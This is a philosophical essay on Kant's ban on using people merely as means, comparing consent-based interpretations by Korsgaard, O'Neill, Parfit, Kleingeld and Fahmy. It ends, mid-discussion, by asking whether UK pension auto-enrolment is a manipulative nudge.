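# Treating people as ends rather than means: manipulation, threats, payment and deciding together, and the limits of states and markets

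## What it means to use a person merely as a means

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out a principle that philosophers now call the Formula of Humanity. It requires each of us to use humanity, our own and everybody else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant meant it as one version of the categorical imperative, his name for a command of reason that binds people whatever they want. Kleingeld (2020) notes in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that opponents of slavery have appealed to the principle and that it has shaped ethics codes for medical research on human subjects. She also reports a common view among philosophers that nobody can say exactly when a person breaks it.

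Much of social life consists of getting other people to do things, which states do largely with threats and markets largely with offers of money. If Kant is right that using people merely as a means is always wrong, it matters a good deal whether taxes, wages and conscription are examples of it.

### Humanity, ends, means and maxims

When a diner orders supper from a waiter, supper is her end, the thing she is trying to bring about. The waiter is a means to it, because he takes her order and brings her the food. He also uses her as a means to wages and tips. Neither wrongs the other. *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the same example. Kant's ban applies only to using a person *merely* as a means.

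Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends for oneself and to act on rational principles in pursuing them, not the human species or kindness. Kleingeld adds that this includes the capacity to set moral ends, so it covers more than skill in choosing means. The waiter, unlike the soup bowl, has humanity in this sense. He chose the job, he may be saving for something, and he could walk out tonight.

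The phrase "as end" is odder, because most ends are things we hope to produce, such as a meal, and people already exist. Kant means an existing end that limits what anyone may do for the sake of anything else. His argument that people are such ends runs roughly as follows. The things we want have worth only because we want them. If all worth were conditional in that way, no command could bind everyone regardless of their wants, so if there is a categorical imperative, something must have unconditional worth. Each of us already thinks of his own existence as having such worth, and does so because he is a rational being, a ground that holds equally for everyone else. Kant admits in a footnote that this last step is for the moment a postulate, and he promises to give the grounds for it in the book's final part. He also sharply distinguishes what has a price, which an equivalent can replace,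 from what has dignity, which nothing can replace.

Whether one person uses another merely as a means depends on the terms of the use, and the user's attitude is not enough to settle it. Most proposals turn on consent, though philosophers dispute whether it must be actual or only possible. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, considered roughly the definition that I use you merely as a means when I regard you as a tool and nothing more. His counterexample is a gangster who thinks of the barista who sells him coffee as an instrument and would treat her in whatever way suited him. Today it suits him to pay for his coffee and leave, and it is hard to see what he has done wrong in buying it. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the definition also misses cases it should cover. A man who borrows money on a promise he will never keep may have scruples about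 his victim, and might hold back if the loss would bankrupt the victim, yet the lying borrower is Kant's own example of someone who uses another merely as a means.

A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, stating what she will do and for what end. One diner's maxim might be to order a meal when hungry and pay for it, while another's might be to order one and slip out before the bill comes. The two behave identically for the first hour, but Kant would judge them differently from the moment they sat down because their maxims differ.

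### Using, displacing and ignoring

A runner on her usual route passes a stranger and enjoys his singing. She benefits from the stranger without using him, because he plays no part in anything she is trying to do.

Kerstein proposes that one person uses another when she intentionally does something to or with him for the sake of her end, and also intends his presence or participation to help bring that end about. The second condition excludes cases in which the other person is only an obstacle. Suppose an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a small child who is about to fall through a balcony railing. The usher acts on the spectator intentionally and for an end, but does not use him, because his presence is not meant to help save the child. The usher could have reached her more easily if the aisle had been empty. Similarly, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that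 bystanders will die does not use the bystanders, though this leaves open whether he may drop the bombs.

Kleingeld thinks that whether someone is using another person merely as a means depends on her own reasoning, because Kant addresses his formula to the person acting and asks her to examine her own principles. Kleingeld imagines a woman at a music festival who, to keep out of the mud, sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag. It is actually a man in a drunken coma. An onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat, but she believes she is sitting on a bag, so on Kleingeld's view she is not using him merely as a means.

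It is less clear whether someone is using another person when he acts for her good. Kerstein's account implies that a doctor uses the patient whose life she is saving, which Parfit found implausible. Kleingeld denies that a bystander who resuscitates a collapsed jogger is using her, unless he has been searching parks for someone whose rescue would make him famous.

Acting well takes much more than not using people merely as means. A man who hears a swimmer crying for help and walks on ignores her without using her. Kant condemns him on the grounds that if other people are ends in themselves, we should make their ends our own as far as possible. Someone who never helps anybody fails to do this, even if he takes nothing from anyone. Contempt and humiliation can also wrong a person without using her.

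Some philosophers would widen the ban to cover wrongs that don't involve using anyone. Japa Pallikkathayil suggests that I treat you merely as a means whenever I violate your rights or express a denial of your equal standing. Shoving you aside as I flee a crime would then count, as would ridiculing you. Kerstein replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, that this has little to do with the ordinary meaning of using someone, and that Kant's own examples involve use. Kleingeld traces some of the confusion to two influential English translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, who wrote "treat" where Kant's German has "use". The narrower reading seems better. It makes clear what the ban covers, and sneering at people or refusing to help them is still wrong because it violates the demand to respect people as ends.

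### Four ways to get a neighbour to help you move

Suppose you are moving house on Saturday and want your neighbour to carry boxes. Her carrying them is a means to emptying your flat, so you will be using her however you get her help.

You could mislead her by saying that you have hurt your back when you have not. She will probably come, and nothing stops her from refusing. But she would be agreeing to help an injured neighbour, when in fact you just want to lift fewer boxes. Her judgement works well, but it relies on a false reason that you gave her. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard gives the Kantian view that lies violate the autonomy of the person who hears them. On that view, your lie wrongs her even if she enjoys her Saturday. More subtly, you could ask her in front of friends, so that refusing would embarrass her. This is manipulation, which gets round a person's judgement or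 misuses it, and it need not involve a false statement.

You could threaten your neighbour by saying you will wreck her bicycle unless she turns up on Saturday. She now knows exactly what you want, but you have made her choose between staying at home and keeping her bicycle, when both were already hers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline unless she complies, and plenty of threats are unobjectionable. A coach may threaten her players with laps if they come late to practice. According to *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), it seems no accident that the thing threatened in such cases is itself permissible. Wrecking the bicycle is not permissible, whatever your neighbour does on Saturday. Threatening to tell the landlord about her forbidden cat would be a harder case, since you may well be free to tell him.

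You could also offer your neighbour eighty pounds to carry the boxes. If she says no, she is no worse off than before, so the offer seems only to add to her options. But the two of you need not share an end. She wants the money and would happily carry someone else's boxes for it, and you would accept help from anyone strong enough. The diner and the waiter are in the same position, and Kant did not object to such exchanges in themselves. Kleingeld cites Kant's lectures on natural law, where he allows a master to use a hired servant on the condition that "He must also will it." If you know that your neighbour is behind with her rent, however, you may be able to hire her for twenty pounds because she has nowhere else to turn. Many people would call that exploitation even though she agrees to it.

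The remaining way is to decide with her what to do. You tell her that you are moving on Saturday and dreading it. Perhaps she is free only in the morning, or knows somebody with a van, or has bad knees and would rather mind the children. Perhaps she says no, and you manage without her. If you agree on a plan, you do so for reasons that each of you can accept as your own, and getting you moved becomes an end you share because you have both chosen it.

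Deciding together is the case to compare with lies, threats and payment. Kant complains that a person who violates the rights of others forgets that they must be able to "contain in themselves the end of precisely the same action". When you decide with your neighbour, she holds that end herself. If you lie to her, she cannot see your end. If you threaten her, it makes no difference what she thinks of it, and if you pay her, you never need to ask what she thinks. Korsgaard, in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, describes people who deal with each other in this way as having given up "force and guile", each expecting the other to respect her reasons and value her ends.

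It does not follow that Kant requires people to decide together in every interaction. A diner does not work out a common purpose for the evening with her waiter, and a principle that made this wrong would be hard to take seriously. Much of the philosophical debate over "merely" is about how far short of deciding together people may permissibly fall.

### Ethics and right

Kant judged conduct by two standards. Ethics governs the maxims people act on, while right, the standard for laws and courts, governs only their outward conduct toward each other. Kant's *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* explains the difference by motive. A law of right requires an action but allows any motive for it, including fear of enforcement. Ethics also requires people to do their duty because it is their duty. A court can therefore make a debtor pay a creditor, but it can't make the debtor pay out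 of honesty.

In *The Science of Right*, Kant holds that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. I may be indifferent to your freedom, or even wish to infringe it, but I do you no wrong in this sense until I act on that wish.

The relevant freedom is independence, which means not being subject to another person's choice about how you and your powers are used. A person can be left alone and still lack independence. A chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant’s Political Theory* (2025) gives the example of a slave whose master allows him a break. Nobody is interfering with him, but the master alone decides when the break ends, so he is unfree throughout it. Independence also does not include a right to be helped. You may knock on your neighbour's door and propose something, but you have no right to her cooperation.

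Scholars disagree about whether this is what Kant meant by outward freedom. Some take him to mean free choice as such, others the ability to move about in space. Another chapter in Brecher and Hirsch argues that he meant freedom from obligations that others impose at their own discretion. The chapter concedes that this reading has difficulty with assault, because a punch puts its victim under no new obligation. The idea of being one's own master, a phrase Kant himself uses, accounts for assault more easily.

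An act can satisfy right and still fail ethics. Kant's shopkeeper charges children the proper price because cheating them would be bad for business. His customers have no complaint against him in right, but his maxim is still bad. Kleingeld similarly says that the would-be hero in the park does nothing impermissible in reviving the jogger, but uses her merely as a means to his own glory. More surprisingly, Kant holds that a lie breaches right only when it directly infringes what belongs to someone, as when a swindler claims that you signed a contract you never signed. Otherwise, it is up to the hearer whether to believe it. By that test, the story about your back may not violate your neighbour's rights, although one could reply that her Saturday's labour belonged to her and you obtained it by fraud.

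Kant counts every duty of right as a duty of ethics too, so nobody can knowingly violate another person's independence while acting on a good maxim. But someone can do so unknowingly. The woman at the festival was sitting on somebody while following a blameless principle of keeping out of the mud. Honest neighbours who each believe that a strip of land is theirs can wrong one another without any ill will, and Kant's argument for the state begins from such disputes.

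### The question about states and markets

Right also differs from ethics in that others may enforce it. Kant reasons that if an action wrongly hinders someone's freedom, force that stops the action is a hindrance to a hindrance, and is consistent with everyone's freedom. This argument allows for police and courts, but it is less clear how much else it allows.

Not all state force uses the people it falls on. Kleingeld suggests that an officer who recaptures fairly tried convicts after they escape is not using them, whereas one who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot is. But taxes take people's money for purposes they may not share, conscription takes their bodies, and the state backs both with threats. Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, defends official force on the ground that without it arbitrary individual force prevails, even among people who act in good faith. If he is right,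 the state's threats may make independence possible, and so might pass the standard of right. Even then, it is doubtful that a taxpayer who pays only to stay out of prison "contains the end" of the public hospital the tax funds.

Markets look safer because people can refuse an offer. But in *The possibility of exchange*, Julius (2013) criticises coercion with a principle of independence that seems to condemn exchange as well, though he argues that exchange, properly understood, upholds independence. Kant held that skill and diligence in work have a market price but persons do not, yet workers have to be present themselves to supply the skill that a wage buys. For both a tax office and an employer, one has to ask whether the people they deal with remain independent and could take as their own the ends they are made or paid to serve.

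## The lying promise and the tests of consent

Kant's main example of using another person merely as a means is a false promise to repay a loan. A man needs money and knows that nobody will lend it to him unless he promises to pay it back, so he promises, knowing that he never can. Kant objects that the man wants to use the lender "without the other at the same time containing in himself the end", and adds that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". Most modern accounts of the ban on using people merely as means are based on these two remarks. Their proponents disagree about what the lender would have to agree to, and about the sense in which Kant meant "cannot".

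### Why the lender cannot hold the borrower's end

To contain someone's end is to share it, which means having chosen it too. The borrower may have several ends, and the lender may well share some of them. If the borrower wants the money for cancer research, for example, the lender may well want cancer cured too. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore looks at the end the borrower means to achieve directly by using the lender, which is to get the money without ever repaying it.

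The lender chooses to lend his money for a limited time, but the borrower means to keep it for good and hides this with his promise. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that the lender never gets a chance to choose the end he is contributing to, even if he would not have minded.

Suppose the lender knows that the promise is a lie, but wants the borrower to have the money and hands it over anyway. He seems to share the borrower's end and to agree to the whole transaction. Korsgaard replies that he still cannot accept the false promise. If he tells the borrower to forget the promise and take the cash, he is giving a handout. If he keeps quiet and plays along, he is only pretending to accept a promise. A lying promise works only on someone who does not know it is a lie, so if the lender knows enough to agree to the transaction, it is no longer a lying promise.

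### Three versions of end sharing

Thomas Hill, an American Kant scholar, takes Kant to mean that the lender logically cannot share the borrower's end of never repaying the money. Lending money, unlike giving it away, involves believing that it will come back, so someone who shared that end would not be making a loan. Kerstein doubts that sharing the end is quite impossible, since a lender might expect repayment but hope for a default that would ruin the borrower's reputation. Lina Papadaki, another Kant scholar, answers that a real lender must also want his money back.

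Robbery is a harder case for this version. A man with a gun demands $100 from a passer-by who had already been planning to give him $100. She does not recognise him and pays because of the gun. This coincidence is very unlikely but logically possible, so under this version a mugging would not count as using someone merely as a means.

Korsgaard's version avoids this. On her view, you cannot share my end if the way I act prevents you from choosing whether to contribute to it. The borrower and the mugger both prevent this choice, but so do the hikers in an example from Kerstein. A group of young men, lost in the Rocky Mountains without water, spot a man whose car they saw parked near theirs. They follow him down, and because they are embarrassed, they make sure he never notices. He cannot choose whether to guide them, yet it seems harsh to say that they have used him merely as a means. Papadaki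 would add that the person must have a right to make the choice. This probably gives the right answer about the hikers, but one now has to know people's rights before applying the test.

On the third version, it would be irrational for the lender to share the end. Kant held that anyone who wills an end must will the necessary means within his power or give up the end. The lender intends to pay his rent with the money when it comes back, so if he also willed that it never come back, he would be undermining his own plan. On Kerstein's full condition, a person cannot share the end of someone who uses him if he has another end that he could not rationally pursue alongside it, and that he would refuse to give up even if he knew what was likely to follow. A patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding cannot, in this sense, share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs.

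Competitive sport is a difficult case for this condition. Two players may each want to finish as the year's top player, which only one can do. Each uses the other in trying to win. Neither can rationally share the other's end, and neither would give up her own. The condition therefore implies that they use each other merely as means, even if both play fair. They seem blameless because they freely entered the competition, and that consent has little to do with whether their ends are compatible.

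### Could the lender have agreed?

Korsgaard also holds that you use someone merely as a means if she cannot possibly assent to your way of acting. She can assent only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it, so any action that depends on her ignorance or powerlessness fails this test. The lying promise depends on ignorance. Theft depends on ignorance or powerlessness, and it fails even if the thief takes something the owner was about to give him. Korsgaard compares the liar to someone working a machine, looking for the lever that will make the hearer's reason produce the result he wants.

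Kleingeld objects that this test permits a surgeon to kill a healthy man and divide his organs among five dying patients, since an extreme altruist could agree to the same operation. The verdict depends on how one describes what the surgeon does. A man could agree to her using his organs to save five people, but not to her taking them without his agreement. Korsgaard could insist on the second description, since the surgeon relies on his being unable to stop her. But then his agreement is impossible only because the description includes his lack of consent, and the test has become one of actual consent.

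Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, holds that people can consent to an action only if they could avert or modify it by refusing. The word "modify" causes a small problem, because a mugger's victim who bargains him down to half her money has modified the robbery, but nobody would say she was free to refuse it. Kerstein, in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks O'Neill cannot have meant that such a victim could consent, because she says elsewhere that coercion rules out dissent.

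The more serious objection is that people often cannot refuse acts that are morally permissible. A jogger who collapses unconscious in the park cannot consent to a passer-by's resuscitating her, and a suspect cannot avert arrest by refusing to cooperate. In *Never Merely as a Means*, Fahmy (2022) treats these two cases as enough to refute O'Neill's account.

The test could cover only cases in which the person using another has himself made consent impossible. The passer-by would then pass, because he did not knock the jogger out. But Kerstein points out, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a man who sexually assaults someone drugged by a stranger would pass too. You would still fail for lying to your sister-in-law about your plans so that she does not give away your wife's surprise party. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, replies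 that most of the supposedly absurd results rest on a misunderstanding of the test, and that the rest are not absurd.

Korsgaard accepts that her test condemns every lie, including the one in Kant's example of a murderer at the door who asks whether your friend is at home. Kant held that you may not lie even then, and that if you do, you are responsible for whatever follows. Korsgaard finds that another version of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Universal Law, permits the lie. That formula forbids maxims that could not work if everyone acted on them. It rules out lying promises because if everyone short of money made them, no one would believe them. But the murderer assumes you do not know he is a murderer, so he would still believe the answer even if everyone lied to murderers.

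The lie still fails under the Formula of Humanity, because it works only if the murderer does not know it is a lie. Korsgaard concludes that the formula describes an ideal of how people should deal with each other, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil, which may allow or even require what the ideal forbids. A simpler reply may be that the murderer is more like a spectator whom an usher pushes aside than like a lender, because the householder wants him gone and has no use for him.

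O'Neill also puts the test in terms of maxims. She writes that using someone merely as a means is acting on a maxim that the other person "cannot also adopt". The lender cannot adopt the borrower's maxim of deceiving him. Kleingeld replies that a drowning man cannot agree to the maxim of a passer-by who never helps anyone, although the passer-by is not using him. Limiting the test to people who are being used could fix this problem. Her other objection is harder to answer, because agreeing with someone's maxim is different from agreeing to be used. A lender may think it an excellent principle to borrow only what one can repay, and still not want to lend to a borrower who follows it.

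### The man on the footbridge

Parfit held that a person could rationally consent to some treatment if she had sufficient reasons to agree to it, supposing she knew the facts and her answer would settle the matter. He thought everyone has partial reasons to favour themselves and those close to them, and impartial reasons to prevent harm to anyone. When these conflict, a person often has sufficient reason to act on either. For example, someone who must choose between saving himself from an injury and saving a distant stranger's life might rationally do either.

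A train is heading for five people, and a man is standing on a footbridge over the track. A bystander can use a remote control to open a trapdoor beneath the man, who would fall in front of the train and die, and the impact would trigger the train's brakes. The man has very good reason to refuse, but he may also have sufficient reason to agree, because five people would live. If so, he could rationally consent, and a bystander who drops him without asking may not be using him merely as a means. Kerstein observes that the same reasoning might also clear the organ surgeon of using her patient merely as a means, even if he begs for his life until the anaesthetic takes hold.

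Parfit counted the footbridge result against Kant's principle. Kleingeld thinks it counts only against Parfit's reading of Kant, who never suggests that we may kill, steal or lie whenever the victim could rationally consent. Parfit relied on Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly" agree. But if the lender cannot possibly agree, he does not actually agree either, so the remark fits a test of actual consent just as well.

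The lying promise usually fails the rational-consent test, because the lender has no sufficient reason to give his money to someone who tricks him out of it. But if the borrower needs the money to stay alive, the lender may have sufficient reason to give it, and the lie might then pass. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) raises a similar objection to Claudia Blöser, who defends a different rational-consent reading. Rich misers have a duty to help people in need, so on Blöser's view they could rationally consent to someone's taking their money for the poor, even if they object. Taking it would then not be using them merely as means, and Kleingeld doubts that such a reading is compatible with Kant's strict ban on stealing.

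The rational consent test does seem to permit the passer-by to resuscitate the jogger. Paul Formosa, another Kantian, argues that she has a duty to preserve her life, so she must rationally consent to resuscitation, and this authorises the passer-by to go ahead. Fahmy answers that the argument would equally authorise him to treat a conscious woman who was telling him to stop. This objection seems decisive, because part of the point of asking for consent is that the person may refuse, and this test allows a refusal to be ignored.

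### Actual consent, and the dictator's willing victim

On a simpler test, you use someone merely as a means whenever you use them without their actual consent. The lying promise fails this test because the lender consented to a loan, but the borrower took the money as a gift. Pushing the bystander off the footbridge also fails, as does the surgeon's action.

But this simple version seems to forbid too much. The jogger has not consented, and neither has a stranger you use as a sunshade by moving your chair into his shadow. It may also forbid too little. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects members of the group she is annihilating for dangerous medical experiments. One of them believes that people should always do whatever brings about the best total result. He thinks the experiments will benefit humanity, so he sincerely agrees to take part. The dictator did not ask for his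 consent and laughs when she hears of it. On the simple version, she uses everyone in the laboratory except him merely as a means. This seems absurd, since she treats them all alike and for the same reasons.

Kleingeld's solution is to look at your principles as well as the other person's answer. She holds that you use another person merely as a means if and only if you use her as a means to your ends and do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on her genuine actual consent. That consent must be to your using her in a particular way for a particular end. It is genuine only if she is competent, knows what you are after and what it will require of her, and has not been deceived or manipulated into agreeing.

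Kleingeld bases this reading on the order of Kant's two remarks. Kant first says that the lender does not in fact share the borrower's end, and only then adds, as an explanation, that the lender could not possibly agree. In Kleingeld's view, readers who built tests of possible consent mistook the explanation for the criterion. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also requires both parties to a loan to declare their will.

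The dictator now fails with respect to all her victims, because she would have gone ahead whatever they said. She would still fail if she used only volunteers but did so because it amused her. Blöser proposed a dictator who takes only volunteers because they put up less resistance, and Kleingeld replied that this reason is also a preference. If the dictator valued people as ends in themselves, she would not be a genocidal dictator. A slave master whose slaves happen to agree to a task fails in the same way. If he used them only on condition that they agreed, they would no longer be his slaves. Kleingeld reports that Kant himself defended enslaving Africans and indigenous Americans when he wrote the *Groundwork*, and argues that he gave up the racial hierarchy behind this view only in the mid-1790s.

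An honest mistake can clear someone, as it cleared the woman at the festival. Kleingeld describes a careful researcher who thinks all her subjects have agreed, when in fact one subject's twin signed for her. The researcher has not used that subject merely as a means. But a careless researcher who goes ahead believing her subjects have refused does use them merely as means, even if they have secretly agreed. A mistake also doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for making it. Irina Schumski, another critic, raised the case of a man who believes a woman consents to sex although she is plainly uncomfortable. Kleingeld answers that he was responsible for obtaining genuine consent, and that he uses her merely as a means.

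The jogger's case is harder. Kleingeld denies that a well-meaning rescuer uses her. Her first reason was that the means to saving the jogger is the resuscitation. Fahmy finds this unconvincing, because Kleingeld also holds that using someone's body counts as using the person, and the rescuer plainly needs the jogger's body to be there. In 2024 Kleingeld added that the rescuer may presume consent unless there is evidence against it, such as a living will. This presumption covers only resuscitation, so a rescuer who wants to be famous may not post photographs of himself with his hands on her chest.

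Kleingeld gives a similar answer to Kerstein's case of a doctor who enrols an unconscious patient in a study because only an experimental treatment can save him. The doctor may presume the patient's consent to the treatment but not to the study, so the researchers should ask him when he wakes and discard his data if he refuses.

These answers are sensible, but presumed consent is not actual consent. Kleingeld defends the presumption as better, "morally speaking", than rolling dice or letting people die. Her account therefore relies partly on a judgement about what we owe to unconscious people, and not only on consent.

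### Starting from duties

Fahmy thinks this judgement should come first. On her account, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty X owes to Y. Some duties are consent-sensitive, so the person you owe them to can release you from them. For example, you may not take my car unless I lend it to you. Other duties are consent-insensitive, and nothing that person says can release you from them.

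The borrower violates a consent-sensitive duty. He may not have the lender's money without valid consent, and the lender consented only to a loan. Fahmy suspects that other philosophers went wrong by generalising from this example, in which consent happens to matter. The passer-by in the park has a duty to help the jogger regain her capacity to act, and she cannot release him from it while she is unconscious. Fahmy thinks he uses her but breaks no duty to her.

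Fahmy borrows an idea from the legal theorist Victor Tadros to identify duties that consent cannot lift. If it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for an end of yours, it is wrong for me to do it to you for an end of mine, even with your consent. Kant thought it wrong to kill yourself for an end of your own, because doing so destroys the capacity for morality that gives a person dignity. So I use you merely as a means if I kill you for my own purposes, even if you consent. Fahmy allows for exceptions, and mentions Kant's unresolved case of a man bitten by a rabid dog who kills himself before he can harm others. Her account would probably also condemn the dictator's experiments, on the ground that nobody can license such treatment, without examining the dictator's principles.

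Kleingeld can say that researchers must not ask people to agree to things they ought to refuse. Fahmy thinks this treats two different cases as one. If I lend my van to a swindler, I should have refused, but he has not stolen it. If I agree to become a slave, my agreement has no moral force, and whoever uses me as property still wrongs me. Kleingeld's account does not by itself explain the difference.

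Fahmy and Kleingeld also disagree about theft. A thief takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car without thinking about the owner. Kant says that people who attack the property of others use them merely as means, but Fahmy objects that on Kleingeld's account the thief does not seem to use the owner at all. Kleingeld answers that the thief uses the owner by using what belongs to her, just as he would if he took her kidney.

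Kleingeld does not answer another of Fahmy's cases, which comes from Pallikkathayil. To decide whether to take a coat, you look out of the window to see whether people in the street are wearing theirs. You have not asked them, and would not stop if they objected. Taken literally, Kleingeld's account implies that you use them merely as means. On Fahmy's account, you do so only if you owe people in public some duty not to look. Kleingeld might reply with her 2024 argument that Kant's ban on using people merely as means belongs with his idea of independence, and is aimed at people who take coercive power over others and use them at their own discretion. Glancing at someone's coat gives you no power over her. But if that is why the glance is innocent, missing consent matters only where one person's use of another threatens her independence, and Kleingeld would have to add that condition to her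 definition.

Fahmy accepts that, on her account, nobody can use the ban on using people merely as means to discover what is wrong without already knowing people's duties. She derives those duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end. Someone who says that taxation uses people merely as means would first have to show that it breaks a duty owed to taxpayers, and most of the argument would be about that.

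### How much the ban adds, and whether it can give way

Allen Wood, another American Kant scholar, goes further. He thinks readers make "far too much" of the phrase "merely as a means". In his view, the phrase yields no concrete duties and adds nothing to the content of the formula, which tells us to treat humanity as an end.

Kleingeld replies that Kant divides his four examples into two pairs. The lying borrower and the man who kills himself to escape suffering use humanity merely as a means. People who neglect their talents or refuse to help others only fail to promote humanity as an end. All four fail to promote it, so the division would make no sense if the formula required only that. She seems right that "merely as a means" marks out a particular kind of wrong. Wood could still be right that the phrase creates no duties of its own, and Fahmy's account combines the two points.

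Kleingeld's stress on the word "use" has drawn another objection. According to *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, if the ban on treating people merely as means covers only people we use, the command to treat people as ends should be limited in the same way, so we would owe a drowning stranger nothing under the formula. Kleingeld answers that Kant also speaks of promoting humanity as an end and acting in harmony with it, and that Kant's examples of this do not involve using anyone.

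Philosophers also dispute whether using someone merely as a means always makes an action wrong. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) describes an egoist who saves a life only for the reward. He earns no praise, but he does not act wrongly. Parfit responded by restricting the ban to acts that are also likely to harm the person. Kleingeld would treat the egoist like the would-be hero in the park, whose act is permissible although his maxim is not. She adds that an act is strictly forbidden if it can be done only by using someone merely as a means, as when someone secretly takes a healthy person's organs.

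Kerstein doubts that even this narrower ban is absolute. Suppose two muggers attack a woman and she escapes by shoving one into the other. She uses the man she shoves, and he has no say in it, but few people would blame her. The ban could exempt people who are preventing such treatment of themselves or others. But many would say that we should use one person without his agreement if that would save a million from a nuclear attack. Kerstein concludes that there is always a strong moral reason against using someone merely as a means, and that other reasons can sometimes outweigh it, though he leaves open how strong they must be.

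On his view, a mother who makes a lying promise to pay for her child's life-saving operation wrongs the lender in one respect but may be justified overall. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant would forbid the lie, just as he would forbid tricking a selfish man into giving to charity. Kleingeld adds that Kant wanted a just state to provide for people who cannot meet their own needs, so that they would not have to depend on a rich man's kindness or on someone willing to rob him.

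## The pension plan that enrols people automatically

The lender in Kant's example at least says yes, even if the borrower has lied about what he is agreeing to, whereas a British worker can start saving for a pension without saying anything. Employers have to enrol staff who are between 22 and State Pension age and earn more than £10,000 a year. The employer deducts part of the worker's pay, adds money of its own, and writes to tell her that she may leave. If she opts out within a month, she gets her contributions back. After that she can stop paying in, but the money already in the plan normally stays there until she is at least 55.

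Automatic enrolment makes saving the default, which is what happens to a worker who does nothing. It is probably the best-known example of a nudge, the name that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave to subtle, non-coercive influences that aim to get people to choose better. Nobody lies to the worker or threatens her, but the scheme's designers expected many workers to do nothing and arranged for doing nothing to have the result they wanted.

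### Why people stay in

Most people stay in. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Automatic enrolment*, participation among eligible private-sector employees in the UK rose from just over 40% in 2012, when the policy began, to 89% in 2024. Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher* (2026) reports that 22.6 million eligible employees, or nine in ten, were saving in 2025. About 11–12% of new savers opted out, up from 8–10% in the Department for Work and Pensions' previous release, *Workplace pension participation and savings trends of eligible employees* (2025).

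The same reform made employers contribute, so these figures don't measure the effect of the default alone. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, offers a cleaner comparison. A large American company began enrolling new staff automatically in its retirement plan, with 3% of their pay going into a low-risk fund. By mid-1999, 86% of staff hired after the change were saving in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, who had had longer to join. Most of the new savers kept both the 3% rate and the fund, a combination that hardly anyone had picked when staff had to choose for themselves.

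Some of this is inertia, since opting out means finding a form and making a decision, and workers can put both off. Some workers also take the default as advice, since they may reasonably think that their employer would not put them in a plan it considered bad for them. Madrian and Shea found signs of this among longer-serving staff whom the default did not cover. Those who joined the plan after the change favoured the default fund more than those who had joined before it.

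The default also changes what the worker compares her options with. Once she is in the plan, her employer's contribution seems like something she already has and would lose by leaving, whereas if she were outside it, the same contribution would seem like a gain she had not yet claimed. People generally mind a loss more than they miss a gain of the same size.

Why she stays matters morally. If she takes the default as honest advice, she has learned something from it. If she has spent three years meaning to start a pension, the default helps her do what she already thinks best. But if she is paying 25% interest on a credit card and stays in only because she has never opened the letter, the default is steering her, possibly in the wrong direction. The employer sends the same letter in every case and usually cannot tell the cases apart.

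### How much it helps

The case that the default helps workers has weakened a little. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed savers in nine American plans for longer than most earlier studies had. Workers often left their jobs before they were fully entitled to their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income, and automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate added another 0.3%.

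In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, John Beshears and colleagues (2024) studied about 160,000 small British employers that had to start enrolling workers automatically at different, effectively random dates. Each extra month of enrolment added £32–38 to the average worker's pension savings and £7 to her unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. She was still better off overall, but by less than the increase in her pension savings.

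She may also take the default rate as advice about how much to save. The British minimum is 8%, including the employer's share. The Institute for Fiscal Studies cites a government commission's view that 15 million people of working age are saving too little, so a worker who infers that 8% is enough may well be wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for this kind of research. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to correct for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect, the average fell to 0.04. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided this bias by collecting all the trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. In those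 126 trials, covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

Most of these nudges were things like reminders and reworded letters. Almost none of the nudge-unit trials changed a default, and Maier and colleagues thought the evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. We can therefore learn little about pensions from the averages. We probably need a theory of manipulation for a default that sways more than a third of a company's recruits, though hardly for a letter that sways one person in seventy.

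### Is the default manipulative?

Philosophers have spelled out what manipulation is in several incompatible ways, which do not agree about the pension.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition is too narrow. It would exclude nagging and guilt trips, because their victims think about them a good deal. It would also exclude the pension, since the worker can read the letter, think it over and leave. If we instead counted every non-rational influence, the pension would qualify, because it relies on inertia, which is not a reason to save. But wearing a suit to a job interview would then be manipulative too, because one good suit is almost no evidence of what the applicant is like on other days.

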